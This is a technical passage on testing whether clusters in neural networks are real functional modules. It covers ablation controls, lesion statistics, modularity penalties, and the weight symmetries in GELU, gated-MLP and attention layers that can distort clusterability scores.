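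A related penalty from 2026 shows that disconnecting neurons is another way to get a good-looking graph. Nurisso and colleagues build a matrix with one row for each hidden neuron and penalise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With one hidden layer, this equals $2\sum_i \sqrt{p_i^2 + q_i^2}$, so each neuron adds to the penalty according to its total size and adds nothing only when it has no weights left. On a small breast cancer data set, the penalty disconnected around 18 of 20 hidden neurons. An $L_1$ penalty did much the same, while networks with an $L_2$ penalty or none kept all their neurons active.

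The conservation law helps explain why neurons need a penalty to become disconnected. A neuron can lose all its weights only if $\Delta_i = 0$, and random starting weights almost never satisfy that exactly. A penalty that drives $\Delta_i$ to zero makes disconnection possible. Nurisso and colleagues want this because disconnected neurons can be deleted without changing the function. These neurons complicate the n-cut measurement, so anyone who trains with a penalty should count and delete them before measuring anything.

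### A checklist for penalised training

1. **Train with and without normalisation.** Use all four combinations of penalty and reset, with the same starting weights in each, and log $p_i/q_i$ for every hidden neuron. For an $L_1$ or wiring penalty, where a reset would fight the penalty, compare costs at each network's cheapest scaling.
2. **Match the accuracy.** Train at several values of $\lambda$, plot the score against accuracy on unseen data, and compare networks at the same accuracy and the same number of remaining connections. Accuracy on the training data is not enough. Golechha and colleagues report over 95% on every CIFAR-10 class for a network with a single convolutional layer, which is so high for unseen images that it is probably a training figure.
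3. **Run the rescaling-only control on the unpenalised networks.** Take the limit for the constants from the logged ratios. If the penalised networks' ratios have drifted by a factor of up to 9 relative to the unpenalised ones, let the constants range from 1/3 to 3.
4. **Score every network with an invariant measure.** Use two normal forms, or a path-based score, and treat the shuffles in the same way. For fixed blocks, add $G$ and each cluster's share of the squared weight. Measure the clusters that the penalty used as well as those that a search finds, with the same procedure for both groups of networks.

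## Testing by ablation whether clusters do separate jobs

A good score on a rescaling-invariant measure shows that a network's weights form clusters, but only an intervention such as ablation can show that the clusters do separate jobs. Ablation suits ReLU networks because its usual forms have the same effect in every rescaled version of a network.

### Interventions that rescaling does not affect

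Suppose a hidden neuron outputs $h$ and has an outgoing weight $v$. Rescaling by $c$ turns these into $ch$ and $v/c$. Write $\bar h$ for the neuron's average output over the data and $h(x')$ for its output on some other input $x'$. The next layer then receives:

| Intervention on the neuron | What the next layer receives | Depends on $c$? |
|---|---|---|
| Set its output to zero | $(v/c)\cdot 0 = 0$ | no |
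| Set its output to its average | $(v/c)\cdot c\bar h = v\bar h$ | no |
| Replace its output with the one for another input | $(v/c)\cdot c\,h(x') = v\,h(x')$ | no |
| Add noise $\varepsilon$ of a fixed size | $(v/c)(ch + \varepsilon) = vh + v\varepsilon/c$ | yes |

Rescaling also doesn't change the effect of deleting a single connection. It multiplies every term in the receiving neuron's sum, including the bias, by the neuron's constant $c_j$. Removing one term therefore leaves $c_j$ times the corresponding sum in the original network, and the neuron's outgoing weights cancel the factor.

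Pruning by size is unsafe because rescaling can change which weights are smallest. Anyone who prunes a network before ablating it should therefore put it into normal form first.

Rescaling doesn't change the effect of removing a given group of neurons, but it can change which neurons an algorithm groups together if the algorithm uses the raw weights. The clusters should therefore come from a normal form of the weights or from a graph that is invariant to rescaling. The ablation can then use the network at any scaling.

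### Cutting the connections between clusters

A sensible first test is to delete every connection between clusters, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the loss on unseen data. If the clusters hardly interact, the loss should hardly change. The table shows what happens in the small network with twelve weights when both inputs are 1.

| Weights | Clusters | Score | Each output before the cut | After the cut |
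|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers at 10, 0.1 and 1 | split by depth | n-cut = 0.05 | 8 | 0 |
| One neuron rescaled on each side of the middle matrix | a/b | C = 0.98 | 8 | 1 |
| Cross-connections at 0.1 | a/b | C = 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The split by depth had an excellent n-cut after rescaling, but the four small weights between its clusters carry everything that reaches the outputs. If all of a network's connections run from one layer to the next, cutting between two layers disconnects the output from the input. A classifier would then give the same answer for every image, and its accuracy on ten equally common classes would fall to 10%.

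The two a/b splits have almost the same $C$, but ablation leaves one network with 0.125 of its output and the other with 0.75. These fractions exactly equal the networks' path shares because the small network has no negative weights or biases and its two inputs are equal. In a trained network, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the fraction that remains can be larger or smaller than the path share.

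Two modules may reasonably share inputs and outputs, so one can leave the first and last matrices whole and cut connections between clusters only in the matrices between hidden layers. Cutting one matrix at a time shows where the clusters exchange information. Deleting a connection also removes its constant contribution to the receiving neuron, which may matter more than the information it carried. Adding $w_{ij}\bar h_i$ to the receiving neuron's bias restores this constant part, where $w_{ij}$ is the deleted weight and $\bar h_i$ is the sending neuron's mean activation. Rescaling does not affect this correction.

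The natural comparison is with random clusters that have the same number of neurons in each layer. With four equal clusters, cutting the connections between clusters removes three quarters of the connections between hidden layers in both cases, so any difference in the damage comes from which connections are removed.

Ablation damage is best measured without retraining the network, because accuracy after retraining shows what the network could learn to do with the remaining parts, not what those parts were doing before. Béna and Goodman (2021) ran into this problem in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of their study of two connected blocks of neurons. To test whether a block could recognise a digit, they froze the block and retrained only the layer that reads its 100 neurons. Accuracy was excellent even when the block's recurrent weights were random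 and untrained, because its activity still contained so much of the original image.

### Switching clusters off and leaving one on

Golechha and colleagues use two interventions on the clusters of a layer. Their OFF-intervention sets one cluster's activations to zero and keeps the others, to test whether the cluster is necessary. Their ON-intervention keeps one cluster and sets all the others to zero, to test whether it is sufficient. Running both is worthwhile because the combinations have different explanations:

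| Accuracy with only this cluster on | Accuracy with this cluster off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | The cluster does the job alone |
| high | high | Several clusters can do the job |
| low | low | The cluster does part of the job |
| low | high | The cluster contributes little, or others make up for it |

Ablation results averaged over the whole data set cannot show that clusters do separate jobs, because four clusters that each did a quarter of the same work would all seem necessary. The test requires results for each class, or for each subtask if the task has natural parts.

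In the small network with equal weights, removing the two hidden neurons of either cluster a or cluster b lowers both outputs from 8 to 2, so neither output depends more on one cluster than on the other. The same is true of the rescaled version with $C = 0.98$. With cross-connections of 0.1, removing cluster a lowers output a by 92% and output b by only 17%, and removing cluster b does the reverse. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is the one to look for in a trained network.

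Accuracy on one class can mislead, because a damaged classifier may favour that class. Suppose that with only one cluster on, a network labels every image a truck. Its accuracy on trucks is then 100%, so the cluster seems sufficient for recognising them. Counting how many images of other classes the network also labels as trucks would reveal the bias.

### Controls for an ablation experiment

Nearly any group of neurons matters more to some classes than to others, so a difference between classes doesn't by itself show that a cluster is a functional module. The basic control is to ablate random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer as the cluster. Matching the numbers also controls for differences in cluster size, since removing more neurons usually does more damage regardless of their function.

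With four clusters and ten classes there are 40 results to inspect, and the largest will look impressive by chance. Correcting for 40 comparisons, as with the shuffles, would take at least 799 random groups. A method that needs less computation is to divide the layer into four random groups many times, record the largest difference between classes in each division, and compare the real clusters' largest difference with those, which reduces the 40 comparisons to one.

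Ablation also puts a network into states that never occurred in training. A neuron whose output averages 5 and always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's sums by about 5 times its outgoing weights, which could ruin the network. Setting it to its average shifts them by at most 0.1 times those weights. If zeroing a cluster does great damage and averaging it does little, the network relied on the cluster's constant output and not on its information. However, setting every neuron in a cluster to its average may create a combination of outputs that no input produces. Replacing the cluster's outputs with its outputs on another input avoids this.

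The networks of Rossigneux and Haroun show that ablation results depend strongly on how a network was trained. Their method keeps only the most active of several groups in a layer and sets the rest to zero, both during and after training. A network with two such layers reached 59.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, but only 36.2% when all the groups stayed on at test time. This test removed nothing, so the extra activity alone caused the drop. By the same logic, a network that always trained with every cluster on may fail with only one cluster on, even if that cluster holds all the information the task needs.

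Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If two clusters can each do the same job, removing either one does little harm, so both seem unimportant. Ablating clusters in pairs detects the simplest cases. If removing either cluster alone lowers accuracy by 1 point but removing both lowers it by 40, each can compensate for the loss of the other.

### Lesion tests on ordinary networks

In 2021, Hod and colleagues ran many such comparisons on networks trained without a modularity penalty. They clustered each network with the method of Filan and colleagues, using 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. They then split each cluster by layer, because different layers tend to represent different things. To remove a resulting group, they set all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They did the same to 19 random groups of equal size in that layer.

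Each removal gave two measurements. A group is important if removing it lowers overall accuracy. It is coherent with respect to class if removing it lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others, measured as the largest drop for any class minus the smallest.

With 19 random groups, the best possible p-value for one cluster is 0.05, so the experiment cannot reliably single out individual clusters. Hod and colleagues instead combined the clusters of each network. They ranked each cluster among its random groups, turned the rank into a percentile $p_i$, with low values for important or coherent clusters, and computed

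$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

If the clusters were no different from random groups, this Fisher statistic would average 0.98. Higher values usually mean that more clusters than expected rank near the top. Hod and colleagues also corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

Because the Fisher statistic does not describe a typical cluster, they reported an effect measure too, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$. Here $x$ is a cluster's result and $\mu$ the mean of its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, 1.2 means that the cluster's result is about 1.5 times the random one, and 0.68 means about half. These are the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network:

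| Network and data | Overall drop, $F$ | Overall drop, effect | Class range, $F$ | Class range, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

Important clusters are more common than expected by chance, but the typical cluster is often no more important than a random group. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, ablating the typical cluster does only about half as much damage as ablating a random group, so a minority of clusters must account for the high Fisher statistic.

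The evidence for class-specific jobs is mostly negative. In VGG-16, the clearest case, removing a typical cluster does more damage than removing a random group of neurons, but the damage is spread more evenly over the classes. This may be because the neurons in a cluster lie on the same routes through the network. Removing them would cut a few routes completely, whereas removing random neurons would weaken many routes slightly. A cluster could then be important without having a job of its own.

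Rescaling cannot explain all of these results. Hod and colleagues repeated the experiment with clusters based on rank correlations between the neurons' activities. Multiplying a neuron's activity by a positive constant doesn't change any ranks, so these clusters don't depend on scale, and neither do the lesions. The Fisher statistics for the overall drop still lay between 1.30 and 1.89.

The positive evidence for coherence comes from a different test, which does depend on scale. For each group, Hod and colleagues searched for the image that excites it most strongly, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its neurons' inputs to their ReLUs. If one image can excite the whole group, the group's neurons probably respond to related features. The clusters usually scored better than random groups, and Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters are coherent with respect to input features but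 not class. However, rescaling a cluster's neurons by 2 doubles its score. Dividing each neuron's activity by its spread before the search would remove this problem.

The conclusion may still be right. *Clustering units in neural networks*, published a year later, found that grouping neurons by what they receive gives different clusters from grouping them by what they affect. A test based on class labels can only find clusters of neurons that affect similar things. If a cluster's neurons share inputs instead, a fairer test would break the results down by features of the image, such as its colours or whether it contains an edge.

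### Penalised clusters

Golechha and colleagues changed their claim about specialisation between versions of their paper. The earlier version, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, states that modules trained with the in-cluster penalty specialise. Its evidence for images is the accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class with each of four clusters turned on or off. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, another for deer, and a third could recognise ships on its own. The plots cover only the network trained with the penalty. The paper also suggests that the ship cluster helps with aeroplanes and birds because ships, aeroplanes and birds all have a pointed front, but such patterns are easy to find among 40 results.

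The later version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, compares the clusters with arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks and finds that both specialise by class, so the penalty does not seem to cause the specialisation. The paper no longer claims that the penalty increases specialisation, only that the penalty makes circuits smaller.

Rossigneux and Haroun retested the penalty on ImageNet-100, and their ablation results are more favourable to it than their summary is. They compared an ordinary network with one trained with the penalty and one trained with their own method, which keeps a single group of neurons on. In each network, they divided the second and third fully connected hidden layers, of 512 neurons each, into four groups. They assigned each class to the group that was most often the most active on its images, then removed one group at a time.

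| Training | Layer | Drop on the group's own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap | Most classes assigned to one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 39 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 45 |
| Penalty | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 69 |
| Penalty | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 86 |
| One group on | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 28 |
| One group on | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 28 |

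The drops are in percentage points of accuracy. Arbitrary groups in the ordinary network already have gaps of 7 and 11 points, so a gap of that size does not indicate a module. The penalised network's gaps are about twice as large, which is some evidence that the penalty increases specialisation. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in this study, by about one point on ImageNet-100 and not at all on CIFAR-100. But the table comes from a single training run of each kind, and the penalised network divides the classes very unequally among its groups. In its third layer, one group has 86 of the 100 classes and the smallest has two.

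Neuron scale could be responsible for part of that inequality. Rossigneux and Haroun measure a group's activity by the square root of its summed squared outputs. Multiplying every output in one group by a large constant, and dividing the outgoing weights to match, would assign all 100 classes to that group without changing the network's function. Training for a high in-cluster share can push neurons towards such unequal scales. Assigning the classes by ablation damage on half of the test images, and measuring the gaps on the other half, would make both steps independent of scale.

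The same problem affects another of their comparisons, the mutual information between an image's class and its most active group. It was 0.04 for the ordinary network, 0.05 for the penalised one and 0.65 for their own method. It would be 1.39 if the class always determined which of four equally used groups was most active. The low value for the penalised network shows that classes differ little in which group is most active. But the network can still depend on a less active group, so the value doesn't support their conclusion that the penalty fails to produce specialised modules.

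Evidence from language models is weaker. In their later version, Golechha and colleagues report that clusters in Gemma did not specialise when tested on chemistry questions. GPT-2 small failed on about 80% of samples when only one cluster in layer 5 was left on. One cluster is therefore rarely enough, but this does not rule out specialisation. If four clusters split the samples evenly, with only one able to handle each sample, each cluster alone would still fail on 75%. To test for specialisation, one would also need to know how many samples only one cluster can handle and how many no single cluster can.

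The earlier version counts how many clusters each GPT-2 sample depends on, but defines the count in two conflicting ways. In the main text, it is the number of clusters a sample needs, and most samples in the penalised model need one or two. In the appendix, it is the number of clusters that fail when left on alone. A count of one then means that each of the other three clusters can handle the sample alone, so those three are interchangeable for that sample, which is nearly the opposite of specialised. By the appendix's definition, no single cluster was sufficient for about 30% of the ordinary model's samples, compared with about 1% of the penalised model's. The penalty would then have made the clusters more self-sufficient, perhaps by making the layer matter less to the prediction.

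### Smaller circuits

The later version keeps the claim about circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that did not contribute to recognising it and counted the weights in what remained, which they call the effective circuit. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in the penalised network, so the penalty made circuits about 38% smaller. They report a similar result for MNIST.

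They argue that the connections between clusters are too few to explain the difference directly, since they make up only 0.37% of the model, or 1,024 weights. That count looks wrong, because a 64-by-64 matrix with four equal clusters has 1,024 weights inside the clusters and 3,072 between them, and 3,072 weights would be about 1.1% of the model. The argument still holds if an ordinary circuit contains more than about 3% of the model's weights. In a smaller circuit, the connections between clusters could account for the whole difference.

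The layer sizes may explain how so few connections could matter so much. About 98% of this network's weights are in the matrix leading into the first fully connected hidden layer, where each of the 64 neurons has 4,096 incoming weights. If a class doesn't need one of these neurons, its circuit loses all 4,096 of that neuron's incoming weights. In a clustered network, each neuron sends its output mainly to one quarter of the next layer, so a class that needs only that quarter can do without most of the neurons in the other clusters.

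Smaller circuits make a network easier to study, but they do not show that the clusters have separate jobs, because two classes could both have small circuits in the same cluster. Measuring how much the circuits of different classes overlap, and whether they lie in different clusters, would help test for specialisation. The pruning also has to rank candidates by their effect on performance, which rescaling does not change, because ranking them by the size of the weights would make the results depend on scale. Golechha and colleagues describe their criterion as performance-based.

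### How separate clusters have to be

Ablation results on trained networks leave it unclear how much structural separation should be enough. Béna and Goodman addressed this by controlling the separation themselves. In the 2021 version of their two-block experiment, with 100 neurons in each block, they reduced the connections between the blocks from all possible ones down to a single one in each direction. The network had to name one digit if the two digits had the same parity and the other if not. They measured specialisation in three ways:

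- **Retraining through a bottleneck.** Five neurons sit between each block and its output. After training on the main task, they retrained only the weights from these five neurons to the output, to name one digit or the other. Five neurons can pass on which digit a block has recognised, but little of the image itself.
- **Weight masks.** With all weights frozen, an algorithm learns which 5% of them to keep so that the network names one particular digit. The measure is the share of the kept weights that lie in each block.
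- **Correlation.** They changed one digit, kept the other and measured how similar a block's activity remained. A specialised block should hardly react to its partner's digit.

Each method gives a value $M_{\text{own}}$ for the block's own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ for its partner's, which they combined into

$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

A fully specialised block scores 1 and an unspecialised one 0.

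All three measures of specialisation rose substantially only as the blocks approached full separation. The bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, where the maximum is 0.5. At that point fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections are present, or about one per neuron. The weight-mask measure rose gradually from the start, but not substantially until $Q$ was about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, the blocks had little or no specialisation by any measure. A likely reason is that nothing in training discourages the network from using whatever connections it has.

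These networks use tanh, so neuron rescaling does not affect the result. The study covers only one artificial task and two blocks, and the exact threshold will surely differ elsewhere. The result is still reason for caution about the penalised networks, whose clusters can be much less separate than an in-cluster share close to 1 suggests.

Learned weight masks are also useful on trained ReLU networks, because researchers can use them to search for the weights behind a function without assuming that those weights form a cluster. Béna and Goodman adapted the idea from *Are neural nets modular?*, in which Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used masks to measure functional modularity. Rescaling a network does not change the effect of removing particular weights. It also does not change which weights the algorithm keeps, if the algorithm starts from scores that do not depend on the weights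 and updates them using each weight multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to it. Rescaling leaves that product unchanged because it multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same number. Masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in random networks, so they need a control of their own. Béna and Goodman checked that their masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

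Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle trained some reinforcement-learning agents whose modules had no connections between them. They altered the weights of individual modules before running the agents, and report that different modules handled movement along different axes of the grid. This fits the pattern Béna and Goodman found, although the tasks are also unusually easy to divide.

Béna and Goodman suggest that there may be better ways to encourage functional modules than restricting connections. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, encourage them with a penalty on activity instead of weights. The penalty falls when a layer activates similar neurons for images of the same class and different neurons for different classes, and when its total activity is low. After training, they extract the neurons that are often active for a class, together with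 their weights, as a separate module. The smallest modules had on average 2.1% of the original model's weights and shared 1.4% with one another, and accuracy stayed at its original level without retraining.

Separate jobs are less surprising here, because the penalty uses the class labels, which define the jobs in advance. Rescaling can also lower the penalty on total activity. Making every hidden neuron's output ten times smaller, and compensating in the later weights, lowers it tenfold without changing the function. Rescaling doesn't affect the evidence from extracting the modules, which depends only on which neurons are active and what the extracted module can do. Ngo and colleagues also replaced weak modules in one model with modules for the same class from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by 12% on average on the replaced class and by 3.5% on the other classes. This is a stricter test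 than ablation, because the module has to do its job among neurons that were not trained with it.

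## Applying the checks to transformers

Most transformers do not use ReLU, so their neurons cannot be rescaled without changing the network's function. Other weight changes do preserve the function, and some of them can change a clusterability score more than neuron rescaling can.

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. These vectors make up the residual stream, and GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers, or channels, per token. Each layer has two parts that read the residual stream and add their results to it. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network with one hidden layer, works on each token separately. Before each part reads a vector, a normalisation layer divides the vector by its typical size and multiplies each channel by its own learned constant, called its gain.

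### GELU neurons

GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, which multiplies a neuron's sum $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Compare what rescaling would need with what it gives:

$$c\,\mathrm{GELU}(z) = cz\,\Phi(z)$$

$$\mathrm{GELU}(cz) = cz\,\Phi(cz)$$

These agree for every $z$ only if $c = 1$. Godfrey and colleagues worked out the allowed changes for several activation functions. With no activation function, the next layer can undo multiplication by any invertible matrix, but with a sigmoid, the only allowed change is reordering the neurons.

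GELU allows approximate rescaling because it is close to ReLU far from zero. For $z = 1$, doubling the input gives 1.95, while exact rescaling would give 1.68, but for $z = 4$ the two differ by less than 0.001. The rescaling-only control therefore needs a second limit in GELU networks, such as a loss increase of at most 1%, and it makes sense to report how far the score moves within that limit.

### Normalisation gains

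Write $\hat x_i$ for channel $i$ after the division and $\gamma_i$ for its gain. The MLP's input matrix $W$ has one column for each channel, and we can multiply any column by $a_i$ and divide the gain by $a_i$:

$$z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,\gamma_i\,\hat x_i$$

$$\sum_i (a_i W_{ji})\,\frac{\gamma_i}{a_i}\,\hat x_i = z_j$$

This works for any activation function because it happens before the activation is applied. It affects the in-cluster share $C$ in the same way as rescaling on one side of a matrix, with the $a_i$ setting how much each column's share counts. The gains alone can therefore move $C$ of GPT-2's MLP input matrix anywhere between the lowest and highest in-cluster share of any single column.

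In a small example, two channels feed two neurons, and each channel shares a cluster with one neuron. Both neurons respond only to the sum of the two channels, so there is no division of labour:

| Gains | Input matrix | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.50 |
| 1/3 and 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.74 |
| 1 and 1/3 | $\begin{pmatrix}2&6\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.26 |

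The first column has a share of $4/5$ and the second a share of $1/5$, so more extreme gains would bring $C$ close to 0.8 or 0.2.

Nobody seems to have published GPT-2's column shares, but they take one line of code to compute and give the exact range without a search. For random weights and four equal clusters, the shares would fall in a narrow range, from about 0.22 to 0.29, because each of GPT-2's columns has 3,072 entries.

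GPT-2's normalisation, called LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the channels, which adds another freedom. The $\hat x_i$ then sum to zero, so once the gains are part of $W$, adding a constant $k_j$ to every weight of neuron $j$ changes nothing:

$$\sum_i (W_{ji} + k_j)\,\hat x_i = \sum_i W_{ji}\,\hat x_i + k_j\sum_i \hat x_i = \sum_i W_{ji}\,\hat x_i$$

Combining the two rescalings removes the limit set by the column shares. If we give one neuron a very large $k_j$ and then use the gain to enlarge one channel's column, a single weight dominates the matrix. $C$ then approaches 1 if the channel is in the neuron's cluster and 0 if it is in another. Ordinary training does little to encourage such extreme scales, especially with weight decay, but a modularity penalty does encourage them.

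The repair is to fold the normalisation into the weights before scoring:

1. Multiply each column of $W$ by its channel's gain, and set the gain to 1.
2. If the normalisation layer adds a learned bias to each channel, move its effect into the neurons' biases.
3. For LayerNorm, subtract from each neuron's weights their average.

These steps turn all three matrices in the example into the first one, so $C$ is 0.50 for each. During training, the penalty can include the same steps, so that it is computed from the folded copy instead of the raw weights.

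### Gated MLPs

Many newer language models, including the Gemma and Mistral families, use gated MLPs. Each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, $u$ for the gate and $v$ for the linear branch, and multiplies the two results. With $g$ for the gate's activation function and $w$ for an outgoing weight, the neuron contributes

$$w\,g(u\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$$

$$\frac{w}{c}\,g(u\cdot x)\,(c\,v\cdot x) = w\,g(u\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$$

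Here $c$ can be any nonzero number, including a negative one. Gated neurons therefore allow the rescaling that GELU prevents, but only between the linear branch and the output matrix.

The linear branch is the matrix most vulnerable to trivial rescaling, because the gains rescale its columns and the constants $c$ rescale its rows. Together they can push $C$ towards 1, as can happen with a matrix between two ReLU layers. To remove this freedom to rescale, one can fold the gains, then scale each neuron's $v$ to length 1 and multiply its outgoing weights by the old length.

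### Attention

Each attention head computes a query $q = W_Q x$ for the token that is reading and a key $k = W_K y$ for each token it might read from. The score $q\cdot k$ determines how much the head reads from that token. It then adds up the tokens' values, $W_V y$, weighted by these scores, and writes the result to the residual stream through $W_O$. For any invertible matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$(A\,q)^{\top}(A^{-\top}k) = q^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}k = q^{\top}k$$

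$$(W_O B^{-1})(B\,W_V) = W_O W_V$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$'s transpose. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such changes, give both of these and add that the heads can trade places. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 64 channels each, so $A$ and $B$ hold about 1.2 million free numbers in total. The ReLU network of Filan and colleagues had 1,024.

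These matrices can also create and remove zeros, which neuron rescaling never does. Suppose a head with two channels has

$$W_Q = W_K = M = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have $C = 0.5$. With $A = M^{-1}$, the head still computes the same scores, but the query matrix becomes the identity matrix and the key matrix becomes twice the identity, so both have $C = 1$.

This qualifies Golechha and colleagues' result on modular addition. A change of $A$ or $B$ might account for some of the missing connections in the attention matrices of their completely clusterable transformer.

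Scoring the products instead of the factors fixes this. An entry of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ measures how strongly one channel of the reading token matches one channel of the other token, and an entry of $W_O W_V$ measures how much of one channel the head copies into another. $A$ and $B$ cancel in both products. In the example, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is twice the identity matrix in both versions, so its $C$ is 1 in both, and scoring the raw factors had hidden a real separation.

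### Rotary encoding and query-key normalisation

Two common additions to attention restrict $A$ but leave $B$ alone. Rotary position encoding turns each pair of query and key channels by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. If $R_\Delta$ is the rotation for two tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart, the score is $q^{\top}R_\Delta k$, and mixing the channels gives

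$$(A\,q)^{\top}R_\Delta\,(A^{-\top}k) = q^{\top}\big(A^{\top}R_\Delta A^{-\top}\big)k$$

This equals the original score at every distance only if $A^{\top}$ commutes with all the rotations. $A$ can then only rotate and scale each pair of channels, which reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64 for a head with 64 channels. The corresponding product to score for modularity is $W_Q^{\top}R_\Delta W_K$, which depends on distance, so one should compute it for several values of $\Delta$.

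Query-key normalisation divides each query and key by its own typical size, then applies a gain to each channel. The overall scales of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ no longer matter, and $A$ has to preserve the length of every query, which makes it a rotation or reflection. With $D$ for the diagonal matrix that holds each channel's query gain times its key gain,

$$(A\,\hat q)^{\top}D\,(A\,\hat k) = \hat q^{\top}\big(A^{\top}DA\big)\hat k$$

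so $A^{\top}DA$ must equal $D$. If all the entries of $D$ differ in size, only changes of sign are left, apart from reordering channels together with their gains. The product to score is $W_Q^{\top}DW_K$, or $W_Q^{\top}\Gamma_q R_\Delta \Gamma_k W_K$ if rotary encoding follows, with the two sets of gains in the diagonal matrices $\Gamma_q$ and $\Gamma_k$.

| Matrix | Free change | Reach of C | Repair |
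|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input, RMSNorm (no average subtracted) | Scale each column | Lowest to highest column share | Fold the gains |
| MLP input, LayerNorm | Also add a constant to each row | Almost 0 to almost 1 | Fold, then subtract row averages |
| Linear branch of a gated MLP | Scale rows and columns | Usually almost 0 to almost 1 | Fold, then fix row lengths |
| Output of a gated MLP | Scale each column | Lowest to highest column share | Fix lengths on the linear branch |
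| Queries and keys | Invertible matrix, unless restricted | Can create or remove zeros | Score the product |
| Values and outputs | Invertible matrix | Can create or remove zeros | Score the product |

The table may not list every weight change that preserves a network's function. According to Zhao and colleagues, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, reordering and sign changes are the only such changes for tanh networks, but ReLU networks can have hidden ones besides reordering and rescaling. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes the existence and number of such hidden symmetries as open questions. A repaired score is therefore invariant to the changes in the table, but not necessarily to every change that preserves the function.

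### Rotating the residual stream

One further freedom affects the choice of units. Once the gains are in the weights, RMSNorm depends on the length of the residual vector and not on its direction. We can therefore rotate the whole residual stream by a matrix $R$, provided that every matrix that writes to it gains a factor $R$ and every matrix that reads from it gains the inverse, $R^{\top}$:

$$\mathrm{rms}(Rx) = \mathrm{rms}(x)$$

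$$(W R^{\top})(R\,\hat x) = W\hat x$$

LayerNorm allows the same for rotations that preserve the channel mean. An MLP input matrix equal to $M$ has $C = 0.5$, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into a multiple of the identity, with $C = 1$. As Godfrey and colleagues note, skip connections force the layers they connect to share one rotation matrix, so a rotation that makes one layer look more modular may make another look less so. But GPT-2's residual stream still has about 294,000 free rotation angles, and folding the LayerNorm gains into the weights does not remove them.

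Dividing the residual channels into clusters, as the penalty on GPT-2's MLP matrices does, therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Hidden neurons are better defined, because GELU acts on each one separately. The product of a later MLP's folded input matrix and an earlier MLP's output matrix gives the direct connections from neuron to neuron, and the rotation cancels:

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top})(R\,W_{\text{out}}) = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$$

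Clustering this matrix avoids the residual channels, but the matrix omits the routes through attention. To cover those routes, one can insert $W_O W_V$ between the two factors.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether single units are special in practice. They gradually rotated the final layer of image networks and counted how many units matched a recognisable concept. Rotation lowered the count in a ResNet-50 with a ReLU at that point, but not in a version without that ReLU or in a ConvNeXt, which also has none there. This result supports studying single neurons where an activation function acts on them, but not single channels of a residual stream.

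### Splitting the parameters instead of the neurons

Even well-defined neurons may be poor units if one mechanism uses parts of many neurons. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural alternative place to look for mechanisms if gradient descent encodes them there.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

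$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, and there can be more pieces than rows or columns. For every input, a small trained network assigns each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the pieces by random numbers between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes the $g_c$ towards zero. A piece with $g_c = 0$ can therefore be removed, wholly or partly, on that input without changing the output. The 2025 experiments recovered the known mechanisms of toy models.

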